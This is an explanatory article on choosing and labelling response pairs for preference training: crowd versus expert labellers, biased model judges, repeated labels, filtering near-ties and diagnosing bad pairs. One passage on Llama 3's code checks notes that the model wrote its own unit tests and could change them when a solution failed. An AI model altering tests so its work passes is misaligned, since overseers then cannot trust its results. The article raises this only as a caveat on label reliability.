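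However, ratings from different groups of labellers may not be comparable. In HelpSteer3, labellers from Scale AI mostly rated one response "better", while those from Translated, who handled languages other than English, more often answered "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their labellers differently, or that the prompts in other languages were easier and produced smaller differences. A developer who applied Llama 3's filter would lose many more of Translated's pairs, including much of the data in other languages.

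### How the source of the labels changes the choice

Crowd workers are most reliable on short responses and on pairs with a visible difference in quality. If two long responses differ in only a few places, the interface should highlight those places so that labellers don't miss the difference that decides which is better.

Experts can judge more similar pairs than crowd workers can when the difference is technical. For example, a software engineer may notice that one of two programs crashes on empty input when a crowd worker would find them nearly identical. Wang and colleagues required labellers to have relevant degrees for science questions, professional experience for code and fluency for other languages. They let labellers search the internet to check claims but banned them from using language models. However, experts have their own tastes, so their labels on tone or layout may not represent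 ordinary users any better than crowd workers' labels do.

A model judge makes labels cheap but introduces errors that more labels will not average out. *Cultivating Pluralism* used a judge that was 85.8% accurate on hand-labelled comparisons for one pair of values and 78.3% accurate for the other. The main question for selecting pairs is whether the errors go in a consistent direction. Let $\delta$ be the judge's probability of preferring the first response minus that of the people whose preferences matter, and $\mathbf z$ the difference between the responses' features. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* shows that the average of $\delta\,\mathbf z$ over the selected pairs determines how far the judge's errors move the reward model away from those people's preferences.

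Suppose a judge is biased towards long answers. It prefers the more accurate response 10 percentage points more often than people do when that response is longer, and 10 points less often when it is shorter. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the errors cancel. If a selection rule picks pairs where the more accurate response is longer 80% of the time, the net error is $0.8\times10-0.2\times10=6$ points in favour of accuracy, and the reward model will overestimate how much people care about it.

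A developer can try to estimate the judge's bias along with the reward, but this uses up some of the information in the labels. With one feature of each kind, the information left about human preferences is

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A-\frac{C^2}{D}$$

where $A$ is the information the labels seem to give about the reward, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how far the two effects coincide. In the example, set $A$ and $D$ to 1. If accuracy and length always go together, $C$ is also 1 and nothing is left, because the labels cannot show which of the two the judge is rewarding. With the 80–20 mixture, $C$ is 0.6 and 0.64 is left. With an equal mixture, $C$ is zero and no information is lost. The best pairs for a biased judge are therefore those that separate quality from whatever the judge is biased towards.

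The paper's method selects such pairs, giving priority to errors that would change which responses the trained model favours. In tests on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, it reduced the measured gap between the resulting choices and the best ones by 29.1%, compared with an otherwise identical method that ignored the bias when selecting. To learn the bias, the method needs past comparisons labelled by both people and the judge. If it learns the bias poorly, the advantage can disappear or reverse.

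Automatic checks make close pairs much safer to label, because they can catch small errors that a person skimming the responses might miss. For Llama 3, Meta ran generated code through a parser and unit tests, and returned any error messages to the model. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. Meta used the successful dialogues for supervised fine-tuning, but each failed attempt and its correction would also make a good pair for preference training. However, the label is only as reliable as the tests, and here the model wrote the tests itself and could change them when a solution failed. Tests also don't measure which of two correct programs is easier to read.

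Fact checks also matter because a comparison cannot reveal an error both responses share. If one account dates the Moon landing to 1959 and the other to 1965, a label in favour of 1965 does not show that 1965 is also wrong. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which two models each estimate a quantity and a person can either say which estimate is closer or, at a higher price, supply the true value. Without a meaningful share of true values, the final estimate does not converge on the right answer, however many comparisons the developer buys. Whether comparisons are worth adding depends on how much information they give for their price. The result concerns statistical estimates, so there is little basis for applying its exact allocation to preference training, but it supports spending part of the budget on fact checks.

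### One label per pair or several

Suppose a developer has $30,000, labels cost a dollar each, and labellers make independent errors on 30% of near-ties. The money will buy one label on each of 30,000 pairs or three on each of 10,000. A majority vote of three is wrong when at least two labellers are wrong:

$$3\times0.3^2\times0.7+0.3^3=0.216$$

Taking a majority vote of three labels per pair reduces the error rate from 30% to 21.6%, but leaves the developer with a third as many pairs. Near a tie, a label with a 30% error rate carries 0.16 times as much information as an error-free label, and one with a 21.6% error rate carries 0.32 times as much. Three single labels on separate pairs carry 0.48 times as much in total, so they give the reward model more information than one vote does.

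Part of the loss comes from reducing three votes to one, because a result of 3–0 is stronger evidence than 2–1. If each labeller forms an independent opinion of the pair, keeping the counts recovers the full 0.48. (In that case the majority vote is also worth slightly more, 0.36.) If all three labellers share one opinion and differ only through slips, the counts are worth 0.37, because the labels partly repeat the same measurement. In terms of the whole budget, the options compare as follows:

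| Use of $30,000 | Equivalent number of error-free labels |
|---|---|
| One label on each of 30,000 pairs | 4,800 |
| Three labels on each of 10,000 pairs, with counts kept | 3,700–4,800 |
| Three labels on each of 10,000 pairs, reduced to a majority vote | 3,200–3,600 |
| One label on each of 15,000 pairs, from labellers who charge $2 and make 10% errors | 9,600 |

Here it is better to pay for more accurate labellers than for repeated labels. At a 10% error rate, this holds until the more accurate labellers charge four times as much as the others.

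Collecting several votes on one pair can become more informative than labelling separate pairs when the pairs have a clear winner. At a quality gap of 2.4, three labels on separate pairs are worth 0.16 of an error-free label, while three votes on one pair, kept as counts, are worth 0.20 if disagreements come only from mistakes. Repeated votes help distinguish mistakes from the rare but informative cases where people actually prefer the worse response.

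Cheap labels from a model can supplement expensive ones. COACT, the method that Xu and colleagues tested on mathematics problems, samples several answers and sends a problem to a trusted labeller if the answers disagree. If most of them agree, the model usually labels the pair itself. Trusted labels also go to some problems on which the answers agree but which are unlike those the labeller has already confirmed, since a model can be consistently wrong. The theory behind COACT discounts model labels in the same way as the budget example. Adding 9,000 model labels with 20% errors to 1,000 trusted ones should reduce the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one by a factor of at least

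$$\sqrt{1+\frac{9000\times(1-2\times0.2)^2}{1000}}\approx2.1$$

This assumes that the model's errors are random, which is exactly what a biased judge's errors are not.

Repeated labels are still right when individual labels matter. The clearest case is a test set. If 30% of test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model will appear to be 70% accurate. A majority of three raises that ceiling to 78%, and a majority of nine raises it to 90%. Developers also reuse test sets for many models and read individual failures, which is a waste of time if the label is at fault. For Llama 2, Meta had three people review each answer in the set it used to check whether reward scores matched human ratings. (To find out merely which of two models is better, single labels on three times as many pairs are still more efficient.)

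Studying disagreement also requires repeated labels. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts with labels from at least ten people each, so researchers can see whether a prompt divides opinion. But adding labels doesn't correct an error that most labellers share. If 60% of labellers prefer a lively account with a factual mistake, a majority vote of three labellers will favour it 65% of the time.

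### What to drop after labelling

Many developers discard weak preferences. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use preference data, quotes Anthropic's 2022 account of its dialogue data. Anthropic dropped ties and pairs at the weakest preference level, then weighted the remaining pairs equally. Llama 3's developers used a stricter filter.

Such filters reduce the harm from near-ties, but they are expensive. If each label costs $1 and labellers rate 40% of preferences as slight or marginal, discarding those raises the cost to $1.67 per remaining label. Predicting near-ties before labelling is better, even if the prediction is rough. It may also be better to keep weak preferences for supervised fine-tuning, as MixDPO does, or to give them less weight.

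Dropping pairs because labellers disagree is riskier. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair and kept the three that agreed most. They discarded the pair if even those three were more than two points apart on their scale from −3 to 3. Suppose three labellers prefer the second response and two prefer the first. The rule keeps only the three matching labels, so the preference looks unanimous. This is reasonable if the other two labellers made mistakes, but if they had different tastes, the dataset hides a real disagreement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also helps explain the dataset's high agreement score of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement).

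Their treatment of near-ties seems sounder. When the three remaining ratings average about zero, they leave the pair out of reward-model training but still publish it, so other developers can decide what to do with it.

Any filter can also change the mix of prompts. When Meta kept only the code samples that a model judge rated as both correct and well written, Llama 3's benchmark results initially got worse, because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta solved this by revising the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. A developer who drops near-ties should compare the topics, languages and difficulty of the prompts before and after filtering.

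Developers who keep close pairs for DPO can use two of Meta's changes to the loss. Meta excluded formatting tokens that occur in both responses, because they seemed to give the model contradictory training signals and made it repeat itself or stop abruptly. Meta also added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that raises the probability of the chosen response, which counteracts likelihood displacement.

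### Signs that the pairs were too close or too distant

The easiest warning sign to monitor is a rising share of "negligibly better" or "unsure" ratings. This share rose sharply over Llama 2's 14 weekly batches because the improved models more often gave two equally good answers. For Llama 3, Meta made the prompts more complex as the model improved. This is a better remedy than choosing responses that differ more in wording, which would only produce pairs that look different but are still nearly equal in quality.

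Pairs may also be too close if labels depend on which response came first, or if labellers decide faster than anyone could read both responses. Wang and colleagues checked the effect of order by averaging all their signed ratings. The average was −0.003, so labellers had no overall tendency to favour either position.

Pairs may be too dissimilar if nearly every label matches what the reward model already predicted, or if rejected responses are often off-topic or cut short. A subtler sign is that response length, bullet points or the name of the model that wrote a response predicts the label almost as well as a reward model does.

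None of these signs identifies the cause, so a small relabelled sample is useful. The developer can take 200 pairs picked by the selection rule and 200 random pairs from the same prompts. Each pair gets a second label from the original labeller a few weeks later, a label from a different labeller, and two careful readings with the differences highlighted and facts checked. This adds 1,600 judgements, some of them slow.

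| Result on the selected pairs | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Original labellers often change their answers, and careful readers also disagree | Near-ties | Wider quality gaps or harder prompts |
| Careful readers agree with each other but often contradict the original label | Overlooked differences | Highlighting, shorter responses or automatic checks |
| Original labellers repeat their answers, but other people disagree | Different tastes or criteria | Clearer instructions, or a record of who prefers what |
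| Nearly everyone agrees, and the reward model had predicted the label | Quality gaps too wide | Better rejected responses |

The random pairs show whether the selection rule is causing the problem. If they produce the same pattern, the problem lies with the labellers, the instructions or the prompts. With only 200 pairs in each group, this check will find only serious problems.

To test whether style decided the labels, an editor can rewrite about 100 of the pairs so that both responses have the same length and layout, without changing their content, and new labellers can then compare them. If many preferences reverse or become ties, the original labels mostly reflected a preference for style. HelpSteer3 and Community Alignment include written justifications, so a developer can do a quicker first check by reading 200 of them in an afternoon and counting how many mention the qualities the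 dataset is supposed to teach.
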